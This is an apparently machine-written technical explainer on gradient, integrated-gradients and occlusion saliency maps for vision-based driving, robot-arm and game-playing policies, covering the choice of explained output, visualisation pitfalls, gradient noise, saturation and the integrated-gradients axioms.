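# Gradient, integrated-gradients and occlusion maps for explaining a vision-based control policy

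## What does a sensitivity map of an image-based policy show?

A vision-based control policy turns camera images into commands for a machine. Its input is one frame or a short stack of recent frames, sometimes with other readings such as a robot's joint angles. Its output may be a steering angle, an arm movement or a button press in a video game. Most such policies today are neural networks with a very large number of trained weights, and reading the weights does not tell an engineer why a particular frame led to a particular command. A sensitivity map, or saliency map, gives a partial explanation. It is an image-sized array that scores how strongly each pixel or region bears on the policy's output, usually viewed as a coloured overlay on the frame.

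Lane keeping is the simplest example. PilotNet, the subject of *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), computes a steering angle from a front-facing camera image. Its developers wrote no rules about lanes and instead trained the network on road images paired with the angle a human driver had chosen at the same moment. They then built a method for highlighting the parts of the image that mattered most to the angle, both to improve the system and to have grounds for trusting that it used the cues safe steering requires. It is reassuring if the map highlights lane markings rather than roadside bushes.

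A reaching robot arm is a slightly harder case. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained policies for two simulated arms, Fetch and Jaco, to reach a target at a random position. Each policy received a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels between six and seven times a second. Commands to Fetch had three parts, which moved the hand along three axes, while commands to Jaco had six, one speed for each joint. Some versions also received joint positions, angles and velocities (30 numbers for Fetch, 18 for Jaco). A policy without those numbers has to locate its own arm in the image as well as the target, so a bright patch on the arm does not indicate a fault. If the policy does receive them, a map over pixels leaves out whatever they contributed.

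### Three questions about one frame

Three methods for making such maps are in common use, and each corresponds to a different question.

A gradient map shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the policy's command. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) similarly describes an image classifier's sensitivity map as showing how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score of a class. Integrated gradients (IG) uses a baseline image, such as a black or an average frame, and divides the difference between the command for the real frame and the command for the baseline among the pixels. An occlusion map shows how the command would change if something else filled a given region of the frame.

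Gradient, integrated-gradients and occlusion maps can give very different values for the same network and frame, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a steering network outputs 4 degrees to the left for a frame of a bend and 0 degrees for a plain grey frame. Brightening one pixel on the left lane line by one grey level, which is what the gradient measures, might add 0.002 degrees. Integrated gradients with the grey frame as baseline might credit the left line with 5 degrees, the right line with −1.5 and everything else with 0.5, which add up to the 4-degree difference between the two outputs. Occluding the left line with plain asphalt might reduce the command from 4 degrees to 1, a change of 3. All of these figures can be correct, but the gradient is in degrees per grey level and the others are in degrees.

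Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, mainly distinguish between local and global methods. Local methods describe how the output responds to infinitesimal changes around the actual input. Global methods describe the effect of a feature relative to a baseline. The plain gradient is local, while integrated gradients and occlusion are global. Unlike a gradient, a global score therefore depends on someone's choice of how to represent an absent feature.

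### Choosing the output to explain

A sensitivity map shows how a single quantity, called the explained output, depends on the pixels. For an image classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the predicted class. A control policy has no such default, so whoever makes the map has to pick from several candidates, which give different maps.

The most direct is one signed component of the command, such as the steering angle or the arm's movement along one axis. This yields a separate map for each component. Where the policy chooses among discrete actions, the candidates are an action's logit (the raw score that the network produces before it converts scores into probabilities) and its log-probability. For action $a$ with logit $z_a$,

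$$\log p_a = z_a - \log \sum_b e^{z_b},$$

so a pixel that does nothing except raise the logit of a rival action is invisible in the logit map and visible in the log-probability map. Even a small robot policy offers plenty of choice here. Dai and colleagues divided each part of the command into five levels, which gives the Fetch policy 15 logits and the Jaco policy 30.

Many policies trained by trial and error also output a value estimate, which is the network's forecast of future reward. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made separate maps for the action scores and the value estimate of game-playing networks, and the two generally highlighted very different regions. In Space Invaders, the action map highlighted one particular alien while the value map still partly highlighted an alien that the agent had just destroyed. The value map shifted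 to the new target later, when the shot and its reward were close. A caption such as "what the agent looks at" would fit either map, so readers couldn't tell from it which output the map explains.

The choice also depends on the method. Occlusion only compares the policy's outputs on the real and altered frames, so any measure of difference will work, including a distance between two whole command vectors. Greydanus and colleagues used half the squared distance between the two sets of logits, and found that logits gave sharper maps than probabilities. Dai and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between logits. They also considered the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and got similar-looking maps.

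For robot policies with continuous commands, *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores masked regions by the squared distance between the actions predicted with and without the mask, and argues that this can stand in for a divergence. If the policy's output is a Gaussian with the same fixed spread $\sigma$ in every direction around the predicted action, which is $\mu$ for the original image and $\mu'$ for the masked one, the divergence between the two outputs is $\|\mu-\mu'\|^2/2\sigma^2$, so squared distance ranks regions in the same order. This argument depends on the spread being equal in every direction. An arm command can mix centimetres of travel with radians of rotation and the opening of a gripper, and rescaling any one of these changes which regions score highest.

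Gradient methods are stricter, because a map needs one derivative per pixel and therefore a single number to differentiate. It is tempting to use the same squared distance as in occlusion, but for a plain gradient map this fails completely. Write $\pi_k(x)$ for component $k$ of the command at the current image $x$, and let $D(x') = \sum_k (\pi_k(x')-\pi_k(x))^2$ be the squared distance for some other image $x'$. Its derivative with respect to pixel $i$ is

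$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x'_i} = 2\sum_k \big(\pi_k(x')-\pi_k(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial \pi_k}{\partial x'_i}.$$

At $x'=x$ every bracket is zero. The distance is at its minimum there, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum, so the map would be blank for every smooth policy and every frame. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), which presents a training method built on small input changes that alter a network's output as much as possible, runs into the same obstacle with divergences between output distributions and turns to second derivatives instead. The second-order term is informative here too. If pixel $i$ changes by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then $D \approx \varepsilon^2 \sum_k (\partial \pi_k/\partial x_i)^2$. Someone who wants a single unsigned gradient map for the whole command can therefore compute one map per component, square them and add them up. (Integrated gradients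 suffer less from the problem, since most of their gradients come from images some way off the current one.)

Reducing the command to one number before differentiating takes less computation. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a model outputs a chunk of several consecutive actions. *STAR* averages the chunk into one vector $u$, projects $u$ onto its own direction, and holds that direction fixed while differentiating. The resulting map shows which pixels would make the movement larger or smaller. To first order, it does not show pixels that would deflect the movement at right angles, and for a reaching arm that deflection may be the error someone wants to trace.

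Comparisons between methods can mislead when the methods explain different outputs. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) applies both a perturbation method and integrated gradients to policies that steer a robot through a building according to a written instruction. The perturbation score measures how far the path planned from the altered input diverges, in position and heading, from the path planned from the real input. The integrated gradients explain the average log-probability of the output tokens, with the chosen sequence held fixed. Suppose that blurring a doorway makes the policy less confident but doesn't change its moves. The perturbation score is then zero, even though the log-probability has dropped. Some of the disagreement between two such maps may therefore come from the difference in explained output, and the disagreement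 doesn't necessarily mean that either method is faulty.

### From scores to a picture

The scores are an array of numbers, often with three colour channels and both positive and negative values, and turning them into a picture requires several more decisions. Smilkov and colleagues found that these decisions strongly affect a viewer's impression.

If positive steering values mean left, a positive gradient at a pixel means that brightening the pixel would turn the wheel further left, not that the object there pulls the car to the left. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball classifier, where a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a darker one produce gradients of opposite sign, although both are evidence for a ball. With integrated gradients, and with occlusion of a single signed output, the sign gives the direction in which the actual image content changes the output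 relative to the baseline or fill, which is closer to what most viewers will assume. If occlusion is measured as a distance between commands, the result has no sign.

Many sensitivity maps drop the gradient's sign and show only its magnitude. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists this magnitude as the most common measure of sensitivity, and Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values on a large collection of everyday photographs. For steering, though, dropping the sign loses considerable information. The left line may push the command one way and the right line the other, and an absolute map shows two bright lines without showing that their effects nearly cancel. Ancona and colleagues left absolute-gradient maps out of their comparison because such maps hide the difference between positive and negative evidence.

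Merging the scores of the colour channels raises a similar problem. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024), which studies classifiers of grain images, lists four ways to merge them: the mean, the largest value, the largest absolute value and the root mean square. If a pixel scores +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue, the mean is 0 and the pixel vanishes from the map. The largest value and the largest absolute value are both 3, and the root mean square is about 2.4. A policy that tells a red target from a green one could easily produce such scores.

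When a policy takes a stack of frames as input, there is one sensitivity map per frame. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) presents gradient maps for a steering network of this kind, and the salient features changed from frame to frame. The paper also collapses the sequence into one image, which is easier to print but doesn't show whether the car in front mattered in the current frame or several frames earlier.

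A few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest, so without correction the map is almost entirely black. A common correction is to take absolute values, sum them over the colour channels, cap the result at the 99th percentile and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) adopts this procedure from *SmoothGrad*. The cap makes the top one percent of pixels look equally strong. In a 64-by-64 image that is about 41 pixels, which could be the whole of a small target.

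Occlusion maps often look smooth partly because they are interpolated. Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80-by-80 frame, giving 256 scores, and enlarged the result to the size of the game screen. They then added it to a colour channel, blue for the action scores and red for the value estimate.

Rescaling each map by its own maximum is the step most likely to mislead. As Tětková and colleagues point out, the strongest pixel in every map then gets the same colour, even when the underlying magnitudes differ drastically. The most influential pixel might affect steering a hundred times more on a sharp bend than on a straight, empty road, yet it would look equally bright in both maps. A robot policy that relies almost entirely on its joint readings would still produce a vivid map of the camera image. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) documents a related effect in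 image classification, using maps that show where a concept appears in a picture. Scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum substantially raised the activation on images without the concept.

Ratios carry the same risk. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of the total gradient that fell on the object the robot had to handle, and the share rose when they applied their modification to the policy. The share can rise because the object's gradient grew or because the background's shrank, so the increase alone doesn't show that the command became more sensitive to the object. Their separate masking test is better evidence of a stronger response, at least inside the network. Masking the object changed the policy's internal action representation by a relative 0.056 before the modification and 0.087 after it.

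Tětková and colleagues suggest using one scale for a whole set of maps, set at the 99th percentile over the set so that a few outliers do not dominate. For a control policy, the natural set is a full drive or episode. A shared scale makes frames comparable within one method and one explained output, but it cannot make a gradient map comparable with an occlusion map, because their scores are in different units.

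## What does a gradient map measure, and why is it noisy?

A gradient map scores each pixel by the partial derivative of the explained output at the observed image. Let $f$ be the explained output, for example a steering angle, and let $x$ be the current frame. If each pixel $i$ changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the first-order Taylor expansion of $f$ around $x$ gives

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

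The map is the array of coefficients $g_i$, which are the weights of the linear function that best matches the policy very close to this one frame.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made gradient maps for image classifiers by analogy with linear classifiers, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but its linear approximation at a given image also has one weight per pixel, which is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. If the derivative is large, a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

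Computing the map starts with a forward pass, which runs the network on the frame and records every unit's state. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients for training, then applies the chain rule from a single number chosen for explanation back to the pixels. At a convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights (a kernel) over its input, the backward pass convolves the incoming gradient with the flipped kernel. At a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, the gradient passes through unchanged if the unit was active and stops otherwise. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, the whole gradient goes to the position of that value.

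The gradient has one number per pixel and colour channel. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value across the channels. The map takes a single backward pass, whereas the occlusion maps of Greydanus and colleagues needed 256 altered frames. Making a separate map for each component of a six-component robot command takes six backward passes.

Simonyan and colleagues also checked whether the strong gradients fell on objects. They took the pixels above the 95th percentile of the map as a sample of the object's colours, used a segmentation algorithm to fill in the rest, and entered the result in a 2013 object-localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had trained their network without any object locations. So gradients carry some information about location, at least after a segmentation algorithm has refined them.

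### Jacobian maps of game agents

In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Wang, Schaul and colleagues applied the method to agents that play Atari games. Their network splits into two streams. One estimates the value of the current situation, and the other estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. The researchers computed the absolute gradient of the value with respect to the input frames, and did the same for the best action's advantage.

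In the driving game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map highlighted a car directly in front, but showed little when the road ahead was empty and the choice of action hardly mattered. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) presents similar maps for an agent in a first-person shooter, based on the absolute gradients of the agent's value estimate and policy output.

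*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critical study of how researchers use saliency maps for game agents, calls this family "Jacobian saliency". A network's Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, and a gradient map for one output is one row of that table.

The choice of row can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues report that for a trained agent in the game Seaquest, the estimated values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average value of a state was about 15. A gradient map of the best action's total value may therefore mostly show what affects the value of the state. To explain why the agent preferred one action over another, it would be better to take the gradient of the difference between their values.

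### A local gain, not a contribution

An engineer would call $g_i$ a gain, meaning the change in command per unit change in one pixel. It does not depend directly on how much the pixel contributed to the command. Suppose a policy computes its steering angle as $0.002\,x_1 + 0.002\,x_2$ degrees, where $x_1 = 200$ and $x_2 = 0$ are grey levels. Both pixels have a gradient of 0.002, but the first adds 0.4 degrees to the command and the second adds nothing.

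The gradient is also a poor guide to how the policy's output would change if a visible object disappeared or moved. Shifting a lane line sideways by one pixel can change the pixels along its edges by 100 grey levels, and the linear approximation may become inaccurate at much smaller changes. Greydanus and colleagues raised the related objection that the small changes a gradient map describes may lack physical meaning. For example, brightening alternate pixels of a car by one grey level is a mathematically valid change to the input, but nothing that happens on a road would produce it.

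### Saturation

The gap between gain and contribution is widest when the policy is saturated, meaning its output no longer responds to small changes in an input that helped produce it. Smilkov and colleagues describe such a feature as having a strong global effect but a small local derivative.

Control policies often saturate at the output because actuators have limits. If a policy clips its steering angle to 30 degrees and the network's raw value is 40, no small change to any pixel affects the command, so the gradient map is blank. This would happen on the sharpest bends, where an engineer might most want an explanation. A smooth limit, such as a command of $30\tanh(u)$ where $u$ is the network's raw output, has a milder effect. The derivative contains the factor $1-\tanh^2(u)$, which is 1 at $u=0$ and about 0.01 at $u=3$, so the gradients in a hard turn shrink to about a hundredth. They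 all shrink by the same factor, so the map looks the same if it is rescaled by its own maximum. In both cases the simple remedy is to compute the gradient of the raw value before the limit.

Saturation inside the network is harder to fix. For example, a braking policy might sum up the evidence for an obstacle in a number $s$ and brake with strength $1-\max(0,\,1-s)$. The brake is off when there is no obstacle ($s=0$) and fully on when a large, close obstacle gives $s=2$, which makes the ReLU inactive. The gradient at every obstacle pixel is then zero, although removing the obstacle would release the brake completely. Unlike a tanh at the output, an inactive hidden unit blocks the gradient only along paths that run through it. If the brake also depended weakly on road colour through another unit, the map would show the road and omit the obstacle.

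### Gradient times input

A common variant multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, giving $x_i g_i$. For a steering policy, these scores are in degrees, not degrees per grey level. In the two-pixel example above, they are 0.4 and 0, which are the correct contributions. Smilkov and colleagues defend the product for linear systems for this reason.

The argument extends to some deep networks. If a ReLU network has no bias terms (constants added at each unit), doubling the brightness of the image doubles the output, and the scores add up exactly to the output, $\sum_i x_i g_i = f(x)$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that for such networks gradient times input coincides with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the output backward through the layers. Most practical networks have biases, so part of the output is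 not attributed to any pixel.

The product always gives a pixel whose value is zero a score of zero, even if that pixel matters to the output. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If zero stands for black, the map can never highlight the ball. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) traces one published method's systematic neglect of dark features to this multiplication and recommends dropping it. In many vision systems, the software first subtracts an average from each image, so zero stands for a mid-grey. For a driving policy, the map could then leave out much of the asphalt. The multiplication can also make a map look better than it is, because a sharp edge in the photograph produces a sharp edge in the product even if the gradient has none there.

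### Why the gradient jumps

Plain gradient maps usually look speckled. The maps for the two Enduro frames in Wang and colleagues' paper are easy to read, but Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro found noise mixed in with the important features when they examined four kinds of agent on the games Breakout and Seaquest in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They judged the plain gradient very poorly suited to debugging. They assessed the maps by eye, but their finding matches what Smilkov and colleagues saw in classifiers.

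Much of the noise comes from the shape of the function the network computes. In a network built from ReLUs and linear layers, each ReLU is either on or off, and for a fixed pattern of on and off units the output is a linear function of the image. Different patterns give different linear functions, so the space of images divides into a huge number of regions, each with a constant gradient. The output is continuous across the border between two regions, but the gradient generally jumps because the two linear functions have different slopes.

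A small ripple in the output can swamp the gradient. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the steering angle by an average of 0.002 degrees per grey level, with an added zigzag that has a height of 0.01 degrees and a period of two grey levels. The zigzag is too small to notice in the steering, but its slope alternates between 0.01 and −0.01 degrees per grey level, so the measured derivative is either 0.012 or −0.008. Both values are far from the trend of 0.002, and the second has the wrong sign.

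In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) worked out how this roughness grows with depth. They began with toy networks that have one input, one output, random weights and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient looked like a random walk. Crossing a unit's threshold adds or removes only one term in the gradient, so neighbouring inputs have similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

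Their theorem explains the change by counting paths. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active. Take two inputs such that half of the units in each layer are active for each input, and a quarter are active for both. With $N$ units in each of $L$ layers, about $(N/2)^L$ paths are active for one input, but only $(N/4)^L$ for both. Paths that are active for only one of the inputs add nothing to the correlation, because the weights are random and independent. The correlation between the two gradients is therefore

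$$\frac{(N/4)^L}{(N/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L},$$

which is about 0.001 for 10 layers.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay considerably. In networks that also use batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's signals) and scale each layer's contribution by a factor $\beta$, the correlation falls only as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. The predicted value for 100 layers with $\beta = 0.1$ is still 0.7. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same contrast in convolutional networks on small photographs. Structure in the gradients disappeared quickly with depth in plain networks but was still visible at 50 layers in networks with skip connections.

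These results need care when applied to a trained policy. They hold for random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. The theorem also compares inputs that share only half of their active units, while two successive camera frames would normally share many more. Many control networks are also shallow. With four hidden layers, as in the Atari network of Wang and colleagues, the formula gives a correlation of 1/16, which is low but not negligible.

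Smilkov and colleagues compared gradients across nearly identical images in a trained network. They moved one image in small steps towards a copy with random noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. They presented this result, which covers one pixel in one image, as support for a conjecture. It also motivated their remedy, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

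Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) offer another hypothesis in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, that noise arises when features irrelevant to the decision pass through ReLUs and so receive a share of the gradient. The two explanations are compatible, since jumps between regions explain why a pixel's score changes from one frame to the next, and irrelevant features passing through ReLUs would explain why background pixels have nonzero scores.

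### Checkerboards from downsampling

Some of the noise is regular and unrelated to the image's content. Convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it, often by using a stride (the kernel's step size) of two or more pixels. The kernel then multiplies different pixels by different weights.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. A kernel of two by two weights, three of them 1 and the last one −1, moves with a stride of 2 over an image of 16 by 16 identical pixels. The kernel positions don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else, so the map shows a grid of dots even though the image is uniform.

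More realistic layers have a weaker form of the same problem. The first layer of Wang and colleagues' Atari network has 8-by-8 kernels and a stride of 4, so each pixel away from the border is multiplied by four of a kernel's 64 weights, and which four depends on the pixel's position within a 4-by-4 block. The next layer has a stride of 2, which can add a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels. *ResNet* classifiers, a widely used family with skip connections, contain an extreme case. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that some of their layers have 1-by-1 kernels and a stride of 2. Such a layer discards three quarters of its inputs, so only the remaining quarter receives any gradient through it.

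Max-pooling has a similar effect, because it sends the whole gradient to one position in each neighbourhood. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine-grained variation the gradient contains at each layer of a ResNet classifier. The variation jumped at each max-pooling step, and the jumps largely disappeared when they replaced max-pooling with averaging. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so at least this part of the speckle comes from the architecture and is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

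### Is the noise a true property of the policy?

Arguably, none of this is noise. The derivative is exact, so if it varies erratically, the policy's response to tiny pixel changes does too. Smilkov and colleagues explicitly left open the possibility that scattered pixels are central to a network's decisions.

Herdt and colleagues' results partly support the objection. One of their several methods for removing the checkerboard changes only the backward pass, averaging slightly shifted copies of the gradient at each strided layer. They scored the maps with a deletion test and an insertion test. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and a faster fall in the class score gives a lower, better result. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and a higher result is better. On maps for hidden layers, made with a method related to integrated gradients,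 the smoothed backward pass improved insertion by 0.84% but worsened deletion by 16.2%.

Replacing the strided layers with smoother, retrained ones gave the same pattern, with insertion 2.14% better and deletion 11.8% worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may really depend on some pixels more than on their neighbours because of where they fall on the grid, in which case a smooth map would not show that dependence.

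Muzellec and colleagues found evidence against this. They used the Taylor approximation to predict how a classifier's output would change under small changes to the image, once with the full gradient and once after filtering out its fine-grained part. The filtered gradient predicted the output almost as well. Gradients with shuffled pixels, random values or all zeros did clearly worse. So for the changes they tried, most of the useful information was in the coarse part of the map.

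Both findings can hold because they concern different changes to the image. When a whole patch gets slightly brighter, the effects of a fine speckle of positive and negative derivatives cancel out, so the speckle barely matters for shadows or objects. It matters a lot when a change brightens the pixels with positive derivatives and darkens those with negative ones. Adversarial attacks do this by adding faint, carefully computed patterns that make a network fail. A raw gradient map is therefore the right tool for studying such attacks, and filtering it could hide the network's weakness to them.

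For most other purposes, the objection is weaker than it seems. In the zigzag example, each derivative is correct for a change of at most one grey level and misleading for larger changes. An ordinary 8-bit camera records pixel values in steps of one grey level, so a derivative that holds over a shorter distance would describe the response to images the camera can't produce. The noise is a real property of the function the network computes, but it is poor evidence about which parts of the road a policy uses.

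### Training for cleaner gradients

If the roughness belongs to the network, one option is to train a smoother network. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is the weight vector and $H$ a smooth activation function. When the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the gradient map changes by at most

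$$\sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|.$$

A map is thus stable if the function has low curvature and small weights. (The bound does not cover ReLUs directly, as their slope jumps at zero and the second derivative doesn't exist there. It is better read as motivation than as a guarantee.)

They compared ordinary training of image classifiers with two alternatives. Adversarial training finds, at each step, the small change to the image that hurts the network most, then trains on the altered image. The other alternative adds a smoothing block, which blurs the network's internal feature maps after the first convolutional or residual block and adds the result back to the unblurred signal. The table gives their results for plain gradient maps. Concentration is the Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels carry most of the score. Instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change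 in the network's outputs. Faithfulness reflects how quickly accuracy drops when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first.

| Image set | Training | Accuracy (%) | Concentration | Instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | adversarial + smoothing | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
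| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | adversarial + smoothing | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette (larger photographs) | ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | adversarial + smoothing | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated, most clearly on the first two image sets. It also made them more stable when random noise was added to the image, and the smoothing block improved this further. Relative to changes in the output, however, adversarial training made the maps less stable. The smoothing block partly reversed this, but ordinary training still gave the most stable maps by this measure on all three image sets. The gains in faithfulness were small except on ImageNette. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points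 on two image sets and by nearly 30 on the third.

People preferred the cleaner maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed maps from all three kinds of network to 65 graduate students experienced in computer vision, who rated on a five-point scale whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Ratings of trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. This is slightly worrying because the students gave higher trust ratings to the less accurate networks.

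Bhusal and colleagues tested only moderately sized convolutional classifiers. A comparable loss of accuracy could do more harm in a control policy, because a wrong command also changes the next frame the policy receives. Distillation, which trains a second network to copy an existing policy, is another way to get cleaner gradients. With either method, the map describes the new network, so an engineer investigating why a deployed policy swerved would first have to check that the new network swerves on the same frames.

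## How do integrated gradients work, and why are their maps smoother?

A gradient map describes a policy at a single image. It is blank for an obstacle that has already saturated the brake, and it is often speckled elsewhere. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients (IG) to deal with the saturation. IG averages the gradients from many images in a gradual transition from a baseline image to the observed frame. The averaging also removes some of the speckle.

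### The formula

Let $f$ be the explained output, $x$ the observed frame and $x'$ the baseline image. The images on the straight line between them are $x'+\alpha(x-x')$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. If the baseline is black, the image at $\alpha=0.3$ is the frame at 30% of its brightness. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

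The integral is the average derivative of the policy's output with respect to a pixel, taken along the line from the baseline to the frame. Multiplying this average by the difference between the pixel's values in the frame and the baseline gives the pixel's contribution to the change in output.

The earlier braking policy has strength $1-\max(0,1-s)$, where $s$ is the evidence for an obstacle, and its gradient at $s=2$ is zero. On the line from a baseline of $s=0$ to $s=2$, the derivative is 1 until $s$ reaches 1 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in $s$, which is 2, gives 1, the full braking command. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same function to show why a single gradient is not enough.

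A steering command clipped at 30 degrees behaves similarly. If the raw value rises evenly from 0 degrees at the baseline to 40 at the frame, the gradients are nonzero only along the first three quarters of the line, and IG divides 30 degrees among the pixels.

### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from a list of properties that any attribution method should have. They did so because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty map from a faulty network or from side effects of altering the image.

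Sensitivity, one of their two basic axioms, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this, as the braking example shows. The axiom guarantees less for camera images, because a frame differs from its baseline in thousands of pixels. In that case, as Sarpong and Commey note, a difference in the outputs only guarantees that at least one of those pixels gets a nonzero score.

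The other axiom is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same map. For example, engineers often merge a batch-normalisation layer into the preceding convolution before deployment. This changes the weights but not the function, so the IG map stays the same. Plain gradients satisfy this axiom, so IG does too. Layer-wise relevance propagation does not, and neither does DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input. Both replace gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule generally fails. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists *SmoothGrad* among the methods that satisfy the axiom.

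### Completeness and its proof

IG scores also satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the output at the frame minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes two steps. Let $g(\alpha)=f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ be the output along the line. Pixel $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i-x'_i$, so by the chain rule

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big).$$

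Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)=f(x)-f(x')$ on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the IG scores on the right. The derivative of a ReLU network jumps at its kinks, but the network's output is continuous and the kinks do not affect the integral.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness especially desirable when people use the output as a number, not just to pick the top label. A steering angle is used this way. If a policy also receives joint readings and the engineer holds them at their current values along the line from the baseline image to the frame, the pixel scores add up to the change in the command when the frame replaces the baseline image. The joint readings get no scores unless they have their own baseline.

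Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the pixels. Suppose a speed controller outputs the lower of two limits, 1 metre per second for a car ahead and 3 metres per second for a bend. The straight-line path raises both limits from zero in proportion, so the car's limit is always the lower one and gets all the credit. Shapley and Shubik's older method from economics raises one input at a time and averages over all orders, which gives each limit half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function as an example and call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

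"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies the straight line by symmetry. Any path from baseline to frame gives a complete set of scores, but the paper proves that the straight line is the only fixed path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. It also uses an earlier theorem by Friedman, which shows that fixed-path methods are the only ones that always satisfy four properties: completeness, implementation invariance, linearity, and a zero score for any input that never affects the output. Linearity is useful for a policy with discrete actions because the map for the difference between two action scores is exactly the difference between their maps, as long as both use the same baseline.

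### Computing the map

In practice a sum over $m$ images replaces the integral:

1. Choose a baseline image and put it through the same preprocessing as the frame.
2. Create the images $x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')$ for $k=1,\dots,m$. If the policy takes a stack of frames, blend the whole stack at once.
3. Compute the gradient of the explained output at each image.
4. Average the $m$ gradients separately for each pixel and colour channel.
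5. Multiply each average by $x_i-x'_i$.
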